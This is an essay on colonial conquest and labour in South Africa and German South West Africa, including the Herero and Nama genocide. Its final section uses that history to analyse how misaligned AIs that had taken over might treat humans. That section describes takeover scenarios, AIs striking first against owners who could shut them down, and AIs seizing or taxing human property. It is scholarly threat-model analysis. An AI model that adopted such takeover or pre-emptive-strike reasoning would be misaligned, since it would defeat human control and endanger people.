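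The trekboers fought the San with commandos, or mounted militia units. Adhikari (2010), in *A total extinction confidently hoped for*, explains that commandos suited the Company because they were cheap. It supplied powder and shot, and the farmers served without pay on their own horses. A commando usually found a San camp by its fires, surrounded it in the dark and attacked at dawn. The largest expedition, in 1774, had about 250 men. They reported killing 503 San and capturing 239, and only one settler died. The next year a commando posing as a hunting party shot some hippopotamuses and left them for the San. It came back at night and killed 122 of the people who had gathered for the feast.

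In June 1777 the colonial government authorized commandos to kill San wherever they found them. Records from one frontier district, Graaff-Reinet, list 2,504 San killed and 669 captured in the last decade of Dutch rule, which ended in 1795. Adhikari conservatively estimates 300 to 400 deaths a year across the whole frontier from about 1770 to 1798.

Commandos killed nearly all the men they caught, because farmers thought San men were too dangerous to keep and impossible to train. The farmers wanted the children, who could grow up as herders, and some of the women. From 1775 a master could legally keep a captive child until the age of 25, and many masters kept them for life. In 1792 the government tried to reduce the killing by offering a reward for each San taken alive. Some frontiersmen then began hunting San for the money.

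The trekboers also took land and cattle from the Khoikhoi, who were herders, but they kept many of them as workers because they were skilled with livestock. By 1800 most Khoikhoi on the farms lived much like serfs, and some had joined mounted raids against the San. The contrast with the San suggests that being useful to farmers helped people survive. But as in California, the demand for labor also gave raiders a reason to kill parents and take their children, so it did not protect the San as a people.

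Britain took over the colony in 1795 and soon adopted a policy of protecting and "civilizing" the San. Penn (2013), in *The British and the 'Bushmen'*, concludes that the San were nevertheless worse off by 1828 than they had ever been.

### Peoples too large to clear away

The Xhosa, Zulu, Sotho and other farming peoples of the eastern half of the country were much harder to displace. Beinart and Dubow (1995), in *Segregation and Apartheid in Twentieth-Century South Africa*, point out that these peoples were more numerous than the San and more resistant to the settlers' diseases. They grew crops and kept cattle, which gave them a more reliable food supply and stronger political organization. The Xhosa fought nine wars against the colonists between 1779 and 1879, and some chiefdoms stayed independent until the 1890s. When four colonies formed the Union of South Africa in 1910, whites were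 still little more than a fifth of the population.

The reserves that later governments copied began in the British colony of Natal. Theophilus Shepstone, who ran African affairs there from 1845 to 1875, set aside land called locations, recognized customary law and governed through chiefs. In an essay that Beinart and Dubow reprint, the historian Shula Marks attributes this policy to the colony's weakness, since it had few settlers and the British government would not pay to remake African society. Many of the leading white landowners lived on rent from African tenants instead of farming their land.

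Shepstone's system did not give employers the workers they wanted. African families with enough land could refuse to work on the sugar plantations, so from 1860 the planters brought indentured laborers from India. In 1897 Alfred Milner, Britain's high commissioner in South Africa, approved of Natal's methods for a different reason. The Black population was so large, he wrote, that "prudence, apart from all other considerations, would necessitate their not being treated too harshly."

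### Taxes and land laws

The discovery of diamonds in the 1860s and gold in the 1880s greatly increased the demand for workers. African families could still live largely off their own land, so governments taxed them in cash, which many could get only by working for wages. A member from the Transvaal, the province with the gold mines, told the House of Assembly (1925) that the tax was "the only lever" for getting labor and that his province would rather see it raised than lowered.

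The Cape had tried a more direct method in the Glen Grey Act of 1894, which first applied in the African district of that name. The act gave each household head one small plot, which would normally pass to the eldest son, so younger sons would eventually have to earn a living elsewhere. A man who had not worked outside the district for three months of the year owed a labor tax of ten shillings.

The Cape's prime minister, the mining magnate Cecil Rhodes, was the main backer of the Glen Grey Act. In *The Glen Grey Speech* of July 1894, he compared the colony with the United States, where a strike against the Pullman railroad car company had just led to violence, and said he was "rather glad that the labour question here is connected with the native question." The novelist Olive Schreiner objected that the act forced even industrious, self-supporting people to work for whites. African opponents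 and British humanitarians unsuccessfully asked London to veto it. But the labor tax was hard to collect, and the Cape repealed it in 1905. Thompson (1991), in *Cecil Rhodes, the Glen Grey Act, and the labour question*, notes that historians have increasingly emphasized the act's labor provisions, although people at the time also argued about its other parts.

After Britain conquered the two Boer republics in the war of 1899–1902, officials wanted one policy for the whole region. The South African Native Affairs Commission of 1903–1905 recommended dividing the land into areas where Africans could own it and areas where they could not. The Union parliament did this in the Natives Land Act of 1913. Africans could no longer buy or rent land outside the listed reserves, which made up about 7 percent of the country, and whites could not acquire land inside them.

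The act forced Africans who farmed white-owned land as tenants or sharecroppers to become servants or leave. Sol Plaatje, a founder of the organization that became the African National Congress, wrote that the African had woken up "a pariah in the land of his birth." A second act, in 1936, provided for enlarging the reserves to about 13 percent of the country. *Population relocation and the law* (Haysom and Armstrong, 1984) points out that this was supposed to meet the land needs of 70 percent of the population.

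### How a reserve could lower wages

In 1972 the sociologist Harold Wolpe, an exiled opponent of apartheid, published the best-known explanation of how these areas worked as labor reserves, where families lived partly off the land while the men went out to earn wages. He argued that farming by miners' families covered part of the cost of the mines' workforce.

Suppose a miner's family needs £60 a year, £20 for him and £40 for his wife and children (the figures are invented). If they all live in town and have no land, the mine must pay him £60 or the family will go short. If his wife and children can raise £40 worth of food in a reserve, the mine can pay him £20. A mine with 5,000 such workers saves £200,000 a year. His family also looks after him in the reserve when he is sick or old, so neither the mine nor the government has to.

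This works only within limits. If the land produced the full £60, the man would not need to work at the mine unless he had to pay a tax. If it produced only £10, he would need £50 in wages. Employers therefore wanted reserves that were too poor to live on but not so poor that they contributed nothing. Wolpe thought the 1913 act helped maintain this balance, perhaps unintentionally, because it stopped whites from buying what remained of the reserves and leaving Africans with no land.

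The mine owners described much the same system. Their association, the Chamber of Mines, told a government commission on wages in the 1940s that it could hire workers for less than other industries paid only if the workers kept returning home. Otherwise, it said, "the subsidiary means of subsistence would disappear," and the workers would settle near the mines and need more money.

### Wages and harvests

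Black miners' wages stayed very low. The economist Francis Wilson calculated that Black gold miners earned about £29 a year in cash in 1911, plus food and a bunk, while white miners earned nearly twelve times as much. By 1969 white miners earned twenty times as much, and Black miners' wages bought no more than they had in 1911.

There is less evidence that the reserves could feed the miners' families. By the mid-1920s few families had much food left to sell. An official estimated that a family of five in the Transkei, one of the largest reserves, earned about £4 a year from selling produce. In 1932 a government commission warned that soil erosion could ruin the reserves for good. By 1948 nearly a third of families in the Ciskei, another reserve, had no land to plow.

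If reserve farming kept wages low, wages should have risen as it failed. Wolpe argued that force kept them low instead. After the National Party came to power in 1948 and introduced apartheid, it banned strikes by African workers and tightened the pass laws, which controlled where Africans could live and work. Cultural Survival, an Indigenous rights organization, counted 12 million arrests under those laws from 1948 on.

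But force had held down wages well before 1948. The mines recruited through joint agencies to avoid bidding against each other, and up to half of their African workers came from outside South Africa. When tens of thousands of miners went on strike in 1946, police drove them back to work. The timing of the reserves' collapse is also uncertain. The economist Charles Simkins later estimated that their output per person was well below what families needed but held fairly steady until the mid-1950s. If so, the worst decline came after apartheid had begun and cannot have caused it.

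### Who wanted the reserves

Wolpe's argument better explains why mine owners defended the reserves than how the reserves came to exist. Shepstone was laying out locations about twenty years before anyone found diamonds, and the 1913 act mostly fixed the boundaries of land that Africans already held.

In another essay in Beinart and Dubow's collection, William Beinart argues that Africans did much to create the migrant labor system themselves. Some chiefs sent young men out to earn money for guns while their chiefdoms were still independent. Later, families needed wages but did not want to lose their land or their sons, so they found ways to make sure young men brought their pay home. Beinart describes the result as a compromise between employers and peasants whom the state had conquered but was too weak to dispossess and turn into full-time workers.

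Many farmers did not want large reserves, because people with their own land could turn down farm work. In 1903 Louis Botha, a Boer general who later became the Union's first prime minister, proposed to solve the labor shortage by breaking up Zululand and two neighboring African territories, Basutoland and Swaziland, which would have freed land and workers for whites. Milner's administration refused because it expected the plan to be expensive and cause disorder. In 1906, after Natal imposed a new tax, some Zulu chiefs rebelled, and colonial troops killed more than 3,000 people while suppressing the rebellion.

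By the 1920s some whites valued the reserves mainly as a defense against revolution. George Heaton Nicholls, a member of parliament who led the sugar planters' association, wanted to strengthen the chiefs and communal life. Without them, he wrote in 1929, "we will certainly arrive very soon at communism." He feared what landless African workers might do in the cities. In Wolpe's account, mine owners had a different reason to keep the reserves, because they would have had to pay landless workers more. Since both reasons favored the reserves, support for them does not show which reason mattered more.

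### Sending away the people nobody would hire

In the mid-1950s a government commission under the agricultural economist F. R. Tomlinson recommended spending £104 million over ten years to rebuild the reserves' economy. The government rejected this. From 1959 it turned the reserves into "homelands," each assigned to one ethnic group, and said they could become independent countries. By 1984 it had declared four of them independent, and about eight million people had lost their South African citizenship.

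Meanwhile white farmers were buying machinery and needed fewer workers. For generations many African families had worked part of the year for a farmer in return for a place to live, some grazing and a field. The government phased out this arrangement district by district and had banned it everywhere by 1979. In 1967 it instructed officials to send Africans in white areas to the homelands once they were unfit for work or their labor was no longer needed. Haysom and Armstrong call the homelands "dumping grounds" for people who were old, sick, unemployed or politically unwelcome.

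The Surplus People Project, a group of researchers, made the fullest count of the removals. Haysom and Armstrong give these figures for 1960 to 1982.

| Kind of removal | People moved |
|---|---|
| From white-owned farms | 1,129,000 |
| From African land outside the homelands, or to tidy up homeland borders | 614,000 |
| From African districts in towns | 730,000 |
| Under the Group Areas Act, which segregated towns by race | 834,000 |

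The project put the total number of people removed at about 3.5 million. The government admitted to almost two million, according to South African History Online's *South Africa concedes that almost two million Black people have been relocated* (2012). Surplus labor does not explain all the removals. The Group Areas Act mainly affected Indian and mixed-race people, and most of them stayed near the cities where they had lived. Removals from farms, which account for about a third of the people in the table, fit the explanation best.

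The share of Africans living in the homelands rose from 39.5 percent in 1960 to 54 percent in 1980. At least a million people ended up in crude townships there, according to *Contextualising Apartheid at the End of Empire*. Wolpe quotes a report on a 1966 survey that found almost half the children born in most reserves died before age five. The government was crowding people the land could not feed and nobody nearby would hire into areas that, under Wolpe's theory, employers had once wanted to feed workers' families.

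### Useful or merely numerous

The need for labor cannot be the main reason the large farming peoples survived, because they had held out against the colonists for about a century before mining created a demand for their labor. But labor demand did affect what happened to people who could no longer resist. In 1856–57 many Xhosa killed their cattle because a prophecy promised that the dead would rise and drive out the whites, and tens of thousands starved. Sir George Grey, the Cape's governor, used the famine to break the chiefs' power. He gave much of their land to settlers and brought close to 30,000 hungry people into the colony as workers, deliberately limiting other relief so that they would have to take the work.

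The removals after 1960 are a better test of what happens when employers no longer want people's labor. The government did not start killing the people it called superfluous, although it moved many of them to places where children were likely to die. But the economy as a whole still depended on African labor, and the people in the homelands were often the parents, wives and children of the workers it needed. Africans were also the great majority of the population, and foreign governments were watching. The South African case therefore does not establish whether a small people would have been safe once nobody wanted its labor. The San were a small people, and they were not safe even when the colony was short of workers.

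The need for labor explains the form of white rule much better. It accounts for the cash taxes, the passes, the bunkhouses for men without their families, and much of the pressure to keep African farms small. Farmers continued to evict families after apartheid because they needed fewer workers. *Evictions from farms* (South African Labour Bulletin, 2005) reports a survey which found that 737,114 people were evicted between 1984 and 1993, and 942,303 between 1994 and 2004, when Africans could vote and the homelands no longer existed.

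## German South West Africa: an extermination order withdrawn, 1904–1908

German South West Africa, now Namibia, was the only German colony that the German government thought suitable for large-scale white settlement. In October 1904 the German commander ordered his soldiers to shoot Herero men on sight. In December the government overruled him and told him to put the survivors in camps. Officials argued about the change by letter, so their reasons are unusually well documented.

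The Herero, perhaps 70,000 to 80,000 people, herded cattle in the center of the colony. Settlers were taking their land, traders were seizing their cattle for debts, and some whites cheated, raped or killed Africans. On January 12, 1904, while most of the colony's 756 soldiers were dealing with a small revolt in the south, Herero fighters attacked farms and trading posts. Historians still disagree about who fired first (Zimmerer 2024, *The First Genocide of the Twentieth Century*). The paramount chief, Samuel Maharero, blamed the Germans, and wrote that he had decided to fight after men came with guns to shoot him (*Letter from Samuel Maharero, Paramount Chief of the Herero People*, German History in Documents and Images).

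The first raids killed 123 Germans. Herero leaders had told their men to spare women, children and missionaries, and the men nearly always obeyed, but rumors reached Germany that the Herero had slaughtered and mutilated whole families.

The governor, Theodor Leutwein, wanted to defeat the Herero and then confine them. In February he warned Berlin against people calling for extermination. A nation of 60,000 or 70,000 "could not be exterminated just like that," he wrote, and the colony needed the Herero as cattle breeders and laborers. He proposed to make them "politically dead" by breaking up their society and forcing them onto reserves with barely enough land to live on.

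Kaiser Wilhelm II instead gave command of the war to Lieutenant General Lothar von Trotha, who had fought in East Africa and China and believed that Africans yielded only to force. Leutwein told Trotha that the colony needed Herero workers. Trotha replied that in a white settlers' colony the whites should do the work themselves.

### Waterberg and the desert

On August 11, 1904, Trotha attacked the Herero at the Waterberg, a mountain with good springs. Many Herero had gathered there with their families and herds, apparently expecting an offer of peace. Most broke through the German encirclement and fled east into the Omaheke, a nearly waterless region on the way to British territory.

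Trotha probably wanted to destroy the Herero in battle, and used the desert when the battle failed. He is unlikely to have left a gap in his lines on purpose, as some historians think, because German soldiers died trying to hold the gap and officers wrote at the time that the escape had ruined the plan. The army boasted only later, in its official history, that the desert was meant to complete "the annihilation of the Herero nation."

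German patrols pursued the Herero, shot stragglers and occupied the water holes along the edge of the Omaheke. Thousands died of thirst. Major Ludwig von Estorff, who led one of the pursuing units, found dead cattle heaped around dry wells. He proposed showing the Herero mercy and taking them back, but he wrote that Trotha "wanted them completely exterminated."

On October 2, Trotha issued a proclamation telling the Herero that they were no longer German subjects and must leave the country. Any Herero found inside it, "with or without a gun, with or without cattle, will be shot." He added, "I spare neither women nor children." These quotations are from the translation in German History in Documents and Images, *Lothar von Trotha's Extermination Order (October 2, 1904)*.

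Officers also read the proclamation to the German troops, with added instructions to fire over the heads of women and children to make them run away. The women and children could only run back into the desert. Trotha expected his men to take no more male prisoners.

Some later writers have denied that the order existed or played it down. *The great General of the Kaiser* reports that the authentic text is in Botswana's national archives. *The Prusso-German General Staff and the Herero Genocide* (Grawe, 2020) reports that the historian Brigitte Lau accepted that Trotha issued the order but considered it psychological warfare. Trotha's letter of October 4 to the General Staff, the army's planning body in Berlin, makes her interpretation hard to believe. He acknowledged that Leutwein and others with long experience in the colony wanted to negotiate and keep the Herero as workers, but he believed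 "that the nation as such must be destroyed" or else expelled. He expected his patrols to find the small groups moving back west and gradually destroy them.

### How Berlin changed its mind

According to RallyPoint's *Herero and Namaqua genocide*, Leutwein complained to the chancellor, Bernhard von Bülow, that Trotha was interfering in civilian government and ruining any chance of a political settlement. But Bülow could not give the army orders without the Kaiser's consent, and Berlin did not act on Trotha's proclamation until late November.

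On November 23 Count Alfred von Schlieffen, the chief of the General Staff, wrote to Bülow that one could agree with Trotha's wish to annihilate the whole nation or drive it out. Schlieffen thought that this "race war" could end only when one side had destroyed or completely subjugated the other, and that public attitudes would prevent Germany from keeping a people in complete subjection for long. But he objected that Trotha "does not have the power to implement" the plan. The desert was too big to seal, and the Nama, herders in the south who had fought on the German side at the Waterberg, had turned against the Germans in early October. Schlieffen therefore accepted that the order had to be withdrawn.

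The next day Bülow asked the Kaiser for permission to have the proclamation withdrawn. He argued that it violated the principles of Christianity and humanity, that the army could not carry it out, that it would destroy labor the colony's economy needed, and that it would damage Germany's standing among civilized nations.

The Kaiser took about five days to agree, and officials then spent more than a week settling the wording. On December 8, after the shooting order had been in force for more than nine weeks, Berlin telegraphed Trotha to spare Herero who surrendered voluntarily, except for leaders and people guilty of murder.

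Three days later Bülow told Trotha to house the survivors in what he called concentration camps, a term already known from Britain's recent war in South Africa, and to accept help from the Rhenish Missionary Society, a German Protestant body that had worked among the Herero since the 1840s. Trotha distrusted the missionaries, but Herero in hiding had little reason to believe soldiers who promised mercy. The missionaries did most of their work after Trotha left in November 1905. The new governor, Friedrich von Lindequist, stopped the army's patrols against the Herero, and the missionaries sent Herero messengers into the bush to invite people to collection camps. About 12,000 came. The missionaries probably saved many of them from being shot, but then handed them over for forced labor.

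### Which reason mattered

Bülow's letter cannot show which reason mattered most, because he was trying to persuade a reluctant ruler and had every incentive to use any argument he could find. Zimmerer thinks the government acted mainly because it could see that the strategy was failing. Typhus and malaria were spreading among the troops, and small groups of Herero kept slipping back through the lines. Zimmerer thinks the government also worried that other countries would use the order as propaganda, but he does not think humanitarian concern moved it.

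Schlieffen's letter is the best evidence for this view. He approved of Trotha's aim, so he had no reason to exaggerate the difficulty of achieving it. The timing also supports this view, but less strongly. Leutwein had made the arguments about labor and humanity since February without success, and by November the army had failed to destroy the Herero and had a second war to fight. But Trotha's proclamation was also new to Berlin that month, so the timing fits Bülow's moral and diplomatic objections nearly as well.

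Demand for labor probably did more to shape the policy that replaced the extermination order than to bring about the order's withdrawal. The government gathered up the Herero and put them to work, though it could have let them escape to British territory if it had cared only about saving soldiers.

Fear for Germany's reputation gave its leaders reasons both to restrain Trotha and to support him. The British government had worried about looking cruel in Tasmania, but the Kaiser and his generals also worried about looking weak. *Wo is heute das Volk der Herero* connects their willingness to accept Trotha's methods to the agreement that Britain and France signed in April 1904, which left Germany more isolated just as its colonial war was going badly. Grawe finds that the General Staff protected Trotha from civilian critics partly because it agreed with him and partly to preserve the army's prestige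 after unexpected losses to Africans.

The war also had critics in Germany. In March 1904, before Trotha took command, the Social Democratic leader August Bebel read soldiers' letters describing orders to take no prisoners to the Reichstag, Germany's parliament. The government could not ignore such speeches because it needed the Reichstag to approve money for the war, but it still sent Trotha.

The best-known dispute among historians is about how the extermination began. Isabel Hull and Zimmerer both contributed to a forum on the war in the German Historical Institute's *Bulletin 37 (Fall 2005)*. Hull emphasizes the German army's habits. It had trained its officers to seek total victory in one great battle, and when they did not win that victory at the Waterberg, they kept escalating. Zimmerer objects that this neglects Trotha's racism and intentions, since Trotha had rejected Leutwein's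 plea for negotiations before the battle. Zimmerer has the better evidence about Trotha, but Hull better explains why so many other officers went along, even some who thought the campaign was senseless. Either way, the army gave up extermination when it could not make it work.

### The Nama war

*An Unresolved Issue* (Eckl, Häussler and Akawa, 2024) points out that Nama leaders such as Hendrik Witbooi, Cornelius Fredericks and Jacob Marengo decided independently when to fight and when to stop. These leaders had seen what happened at the Waterberg, so they avoided large battles and wore the Germans down with raids. The Germans again occupied water holes to make their enemies die of thirst.

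In April 1905 Trotha offered to spare Nama who surrendered, except those guilty of murdering whites, and threatened the rest with the fate of the Herero. In a chapter of the same book, Matthias Häussler finds that Trotha was more flexible with the Nama than with the Herero and even tried to negotiate. Häussler suggests Trotha may have felt freer because the Kaiser had given him no personal orders for this campaign. If so, the Kaiser bears more of the blame for what Trotha did to the Herero.

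The Kaiser told the Reichstag in late 1905 that the country had paid "a high price in blood and money," as German History in Documents and Images' *The Kaiser on Southwest Africa* records. Germany officially ended the state of war in March 1907, though the Nama leader Simon Kooper was still fighting from the Kalahari. Because he was hard to catch, the Germans eventually paid him a yearly allowance to stay in British territory and keep the peace.

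### The camps

Nama who surrendered earlier did much worse. Witbooi's deputy, Samuel Isaak, surrendered on the understanding that his people could settle near their home at Gibeon. Instead, in September 1906, the army shipped about 1,700 people, including women and children, to Shark Island, off the port of Lüderitz, a cold, windy camp where Herero prisoners were already dying.

The missionary Emil Laaf described what followed. The prisoners got flour, dried peas and beans, but they could not bake bread and had no way to cook the peas and beans. Guards put food down in front of people with scurvy, and anyone too sick to eat without help could starve. The army made almost 500 men blast rock for a quay, but so many fell ill or died that the work had to stop. On some days 27 people died.

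Laaf reported that when someone proposed moving the camp to the mainland, the regional commander, Berthold von Deimling, answered that no Nama would leave the island alive while he was in charge. Estorff took command of the colony's troops in 1907 and moved the prisoners that April, and the death rate immediately fell sharply. He reported that 1,032 of 1,795 prisoners had died on the island since September. Some of them had surrendered because he had promised them better treatment, and he refused to continue what he called an executioner's work.

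The army hired prisoners out to private firms and used them to build railways. On the line inland from Lüderitz, 1,359 of 2,014 prisoners died between January 1906 and June 1907. By the army's own count, 7,682 prisoners died in the camps between October 1904 and March 1907. Zimmerer estimates that this was 30 to 50 percent of everyone interned. The government released the last prisoners on the Kaiser's birthday, January 27, 1908.

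Bülow had argued that the colony needed these people's labor, but their value as workers hardly protected them. In 1905 the deputy governor, Hans Tecklenburg, gave one reason, writing that the more the Herero suffered physically, the less they would want to rebel again for generations. He admitted that economically "the death of so many people does represent a loss," but he was willing to accept it.

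Historians disagree about whether the camps continued the extermination by other means. Zimmerer thinks Shark Island did. The army locked up whole peoples regardless of what anyone had done, knew they were dying, and printed death certificates with the cause already filled in as "death by enfeeblement". Koessler, in *Genocide Apology and Reparation*, counts the camps as part of the genocide under the United Nations definition. Jonas Kreienbaum, who compared these camps with the British ones in South Africa, attributes most of the deaths to neglect and bad organization, and argues that the camps were meant to end the war, punish the prisoners and make them work.

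Kreienbaum's explanation fits the camp system as a whole better. A government that intended to kill all the Herero would not have sent missionaries to coax 12,000 of them out of hiding. But the explanation does not fit Shark Island after September 1906, where the commander knew the prisoners were dying, had a simple remedy and reportedly refused it.

### Land, passes and too few workers

Leutwein had wanted to leave the Herero small reserves, but between 1905 and 1907 the government confiscated all Herero land and nearly all Nama land, and it rejected proposals to give survivors some of it back. In August 1907 it required Africans over the age of seven to wear a numbered metal tag. They could not own land, cattle or horses without the governor's permission, and police could treat anyone without a labor contract as a vagrant. Unlike the defenders of South Africa's labor reserves, the Germans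 wanted the Herero and Nama to depend entirely on white employers.

The system worked badly. In the Eckl volume, Wolfgang Werner describes how Africans evaded the rules and combined wage work with living off the land, while violent farmers drove workers away. The labor shortage lasted until German rule ended in 1915. A 1911 count found only about 15,000 Herero and 10,000 Nama in the colony. Nobody had made a reliable count before the war, and some of the missing had escaped abroad, but most had died. Leutwein calculated bitterly that Germany had spent several hundred million marks to destroy all the colony's cattle economy and two-thirds of its African workforce.

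### Recognition and the talks with Namibia

German governments avoided the word "genocide" for over a century. Formal talks with Namibia began in 2015, and in May 2021 negotiators initialed a joint declaration. Germany acknowledged that the events would be called genocide "from today's perspective" and promised €1.1 billion over 30 years for development and reconciliation, but it did not accept a legal duty to pay reparations. That September, President Frank-Walter Steinmeier spoke plainly of "the first genocide" of the twentieth century, in a speech quoted in Zimmerer's *From Windhoek to Auschwitz?* (2024). Jakob Zollmann, another contributor to the Eckl volume, notes that Germany paid compensation for damage in the Herero war at the time, mostly to settlers and companies.

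Many Herero and Nama leaders rejected the declaration because the two governments had negotiated it largely without them. Namibia returned to the talks and has since got the payment period shortened to 23 years, according to Windhoek Observer's *Namibia to invite German president to apologise for genocide in parliament*. The shorter period would raise the average payment from about €37 million a year to €48 million. In late November 2026 Namibia's vice president, Lucia Witbooi, said government lawyers were checking the final text. After that, parliament would vote on it, and Namibia would then invite the German president to apologize there.

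The affected communities are divided over the deal. *Push to fast-track N$20bn genocide deal* (Van der Walt, 2026) reports that some representatives want the governments to sign soon. An assembly of chiefs has asked parliament to suspend any vote and hold public hearings first, and opponents are challenging the declaration in Namibia's High Court. According to allAfrica's *Namibia* (2026), a member of the same assembly called in June for N$17 trillion in compensation, about 850 times the roughly N$20 billion on offer. *German parliament revisits genocide deal* (Nangolo, 2026) reports that the Bundestag, Germany's parliament today, sent two opposition motions on the genocide to its foreign affairs committee in October.

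## Whether such motives would lead a dominant AI to spare humans

A misaligned AI is one whose goals conflict badly with what its developers intended. In a takeover, misaligned AIs seize effectively all power by some means other than honest trade and become dominant, meaning humans can no longer overrule them. Researchers debating what such AIs would do next mostly reason from motives that also moved settler governments, such as avoiding losses in a fight, benefiting from others' labor and respecting property.

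The comparison with colonial conquest owes much to *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, by the AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo (2020). Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men. Two years later he took the Aztec capital with about 1,000 Spaniards and at least 80,000 local allies, whom the Spanish later betrayed. Francisco Pizarro entered the much larger Inca empire with 168 soldiers. Kokotajlo concluded that a small force with a modest lead in technology and cunning can sometimes conquer a large part of the world, so an AI might not need godlike powers to do the same. When readers objected that disease explained much of the conquerors' success, Kokotajlo at first agreed, but he withdrew the concession after reading three long histories.

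Kokotajlo used the conquistadors to ask whether an AI could win, but not how it would treat the people it defeated. They are a poor guide to the second question because Spain wanted subjects to tax and put to work. Settlers who wanted the land itself are a harder test of whether a victor would spare the defeated.

### Work and trade

In *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, the economist Henry Thompson (2025) imagines an AI that cares nothing for people but needs zinc to make paperclips. People own the zinc, so the AI must buy it or steal it. If governments are able and willing to punish theft, the AI buys. Thompson then takes away humanity's advantages one at a time.

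Suppose that nobody can punish the AI, but equally strong AIs rule nearby. People can move some of their production to a rival that takes less, so a patient AI takes only part of what they produce and leaves enough to make them stay. Even if people have nowhere else to go, the AI loses by taking everything, because they then produce less the next year. It does better to tax them, like a dictator who expects to rule for a long time.

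In a hypothetical example, an AI that steals gets 100 tons of zinc this year and 20 tons in every later year, while an AI that taxes gets 60 tons every year. Taxing therefore yields 40 tons less this year and 40 tons more in every later year. Under Thompson's formula, the AI will tax if it values next year's zinc at least half as much as this year's.

In the bleakest version, the AI has only one chance to take anything. People then produce only what they need to live, so that there is nothing worth stealing. If the AI wants more zinc, it has to pay in advance. The worst outcome therefore requires that people can neither punish the AI nor leave, and that the AI is shortsighted. Thompson expects it to be patient, since a digital mind with backups has no natural lifespan.

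Thompson's figure of 20 tons is the weak point because he assumes that the AI gets less from ruined people than from productive ones. The AI might instead get rid of the people and put machines in the mines. If the machines produced 70 tons a year, theft would yield more from the first year on, and a patient AI would have even more reason to steal. Many settlers were in this position. Tasmania's sheep owners had convicts to work for them, so the land was worth more to them without its inhabitants.

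A stronger party can also stop people from producing only for themselves. When African families preferred farming to working in the mines, South African governments did this by imposing cash taxes and limiting their land. If an AI needs nothing people have, Thompson suggests that people might pay it to do less damage, but it is unclear what they would pay with.

The law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein also rely on trade. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), they describe the present situation as a trap. Companies own their AIs and may switch off any that have the wrong goals, so a capable AI with the wrong goals has reason to strike first, and humans have reason to strike before it does. Salib and Goldstein give the outcomes illustrative values. If both sides attack, each gets 1,000. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. If both hold back,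 each gets 3,000. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and get 1,000 instead of 3,000.

A treaty not to attack would not help, because no court would be left to enforce it after a successful attack. Salib and Goldstein instead propose letting AIs make ordinary contracts, own property and sue for damage. An AI might design a vaccine in return for computing time, and courts could enforce a bargain of that size. In their model, each trade is worth 3 to each side. After 1,667 trades, the total passes 5,000 and peace is worth more than a successful attack.

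That calculation values a trade in the distant future as much as one today. According to the paper, discounting the future would generally only increase the number of trades needed. But if each side valued every trade even 0.1 percent less than the one before, an endless series of them would be worth only about 3,000, and each side would still do better by attacking. Trades might follow each other so quickly that the discount hardly mattered, but the peace would still depend on both sides caring a great deal about the future.

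It also depends on humans having something to sell. Salib and Goldstein argue that humans might, even if AIs became better at every task. Suppose an AI can spend an hour either designing a drug worth $10,000 or tidying a warehouse. Tidying the warehouse would take a person five hours, but the AI gains by paying the person $50 to do it while it designs the drug. This holds only while the AI's time is scarce. If running another copy of the AI for an hour costs less than feeding a person for five hours, the AI will run the copy instead of hiring the person.

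Nate Soares heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and has long warned that advanced AI would kill everyone. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, he argues that a sufficiently capable AI would stop trading with people once it could rearrange their atoms into a better trading partner. Similarly, the number of horses fell dramatically after the invention of the car.

Salib and Goldstein accept that if humans had nothing to offer, their scheme would not protect them, and an AI's best strategy would again be to seize what humans own. AIs might keep buying land and other resources for a while, but only until they had bought what they wanted. After the equal-wages decision, cattle station owners in northern Australia who no longer needed Aboriginal camps evicted the people living there and did not kill them. That seems more reassuring, but those owners lived under a government that would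 have tried them for murder. Humans whose work was worthless to a dominant AI would need some other protection.

### Property and the fear of being next

In *The case for AI property rights*, an essay last revised in January 2026, Guive Assadi proposes a protection for humans that does not depend on human work. Assadi is chief of staff at Mechanize, which sells training environments to AI developers. In his proposal, AIs would earn wages and own property under the same laws as people, and people could eventually live off their land and shares. The AIs would leave people's property alone because each AI would fear losing its own next.

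Assadi's example is Alaska, where private and state property is worth roughly $1 trillion. The other 49 states could amend the Constitution to strip Alaskans of their rights, and could easily win the war that followed. He thinks they refrain mainly because nobody's property would be safe afterward, and people would stop working and investing.

The argument holds only if there are many AIs that cannot fully trust one another. A single AI that quickly outgrew the rest would face no threat from them, and AIs that could coordinate perfectly would not need property law. Assadi estimated a 5 to 10 percent chance that AIs would rapidly improve themselves through better software alone.

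In AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, a podcast interview from February 2026, the host, Daniel Filan, objected that AIs could draw an obvious line between owners who do useful work and owners who do not, so taking from humans would not frighten any working AI. Assadi replied that today's working AI will one day be obsolete and still own things, so it has reason to oppose a rule that lets others destroy owners who are not useful. The most advanced AIs might not share this fear, but they might still leave humans alone, because weaker AIs that expected to be next could refuse to work for the advanced ones. Filan pointed out that the advanced AIs could seize the weaker ones' computers and run copies of themselves, but Assadi thought the weaker AIs could wreck the computers first.

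Filan also suggested that the right comparison was with how humans treat animals. People take land from tigers and eat pigs without worrying that they are setting a bad example for AIs. Assadi answered that humans, unlike animals, can understand an offer, and gave the example of a man selling ice cream on a beach, whom Amazon does not rob even though he does not understand how Amazon works.

*Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, a page from If Anyone Builds It that accompanies a book by Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, rejects the whole argument. It argues that AIs could respect each other's property and not ours, just as people respect each other's property but don't consider it theft when a farmer takes a hen's eggs. AIs might also be able to inspect each other's minds for honesty, which humans could not do. The page compares a world where humans kept most of the wealth to a city whose laws gave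 everything to its mice. It says such an arrangement would not last, though nobody could predict how it would end.

American history partly supports each side. Colonists who bought land directly from Indians needed the Indians' title to have been valid, and AIs that had bought land or companies from humans would likewise need the humans' title to have been valid. But once most buyers got their land from the government, the Supreme Court could weaken Indian ownership without endangering those buyers' deeds. White Americans kept strong property rights for themselves while taking land from people outside that system, much as *If Anyone Builds It* predicts AIs would.

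Filan's most worrying objection was that theft might spread. Suppose each AI has only a 0.5 percent chance of trying to take human property, and that once one has done it, the others have less reason to hold back. If a hundred such AIs act independently, there is about a 39 percent chance that at least one will start. In the AXRP interview, Assadi found this somewhat concerning and suggested that AIs might police each other, as the United States should have policed the whites who invaded Cherokee land. Treaties required the United States to do so, but it usually failed to act. In 1859 its soldiers protected the people of the Brazos reservation, but only long enough to move them out of Texas.

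### Jackson and Tasmania

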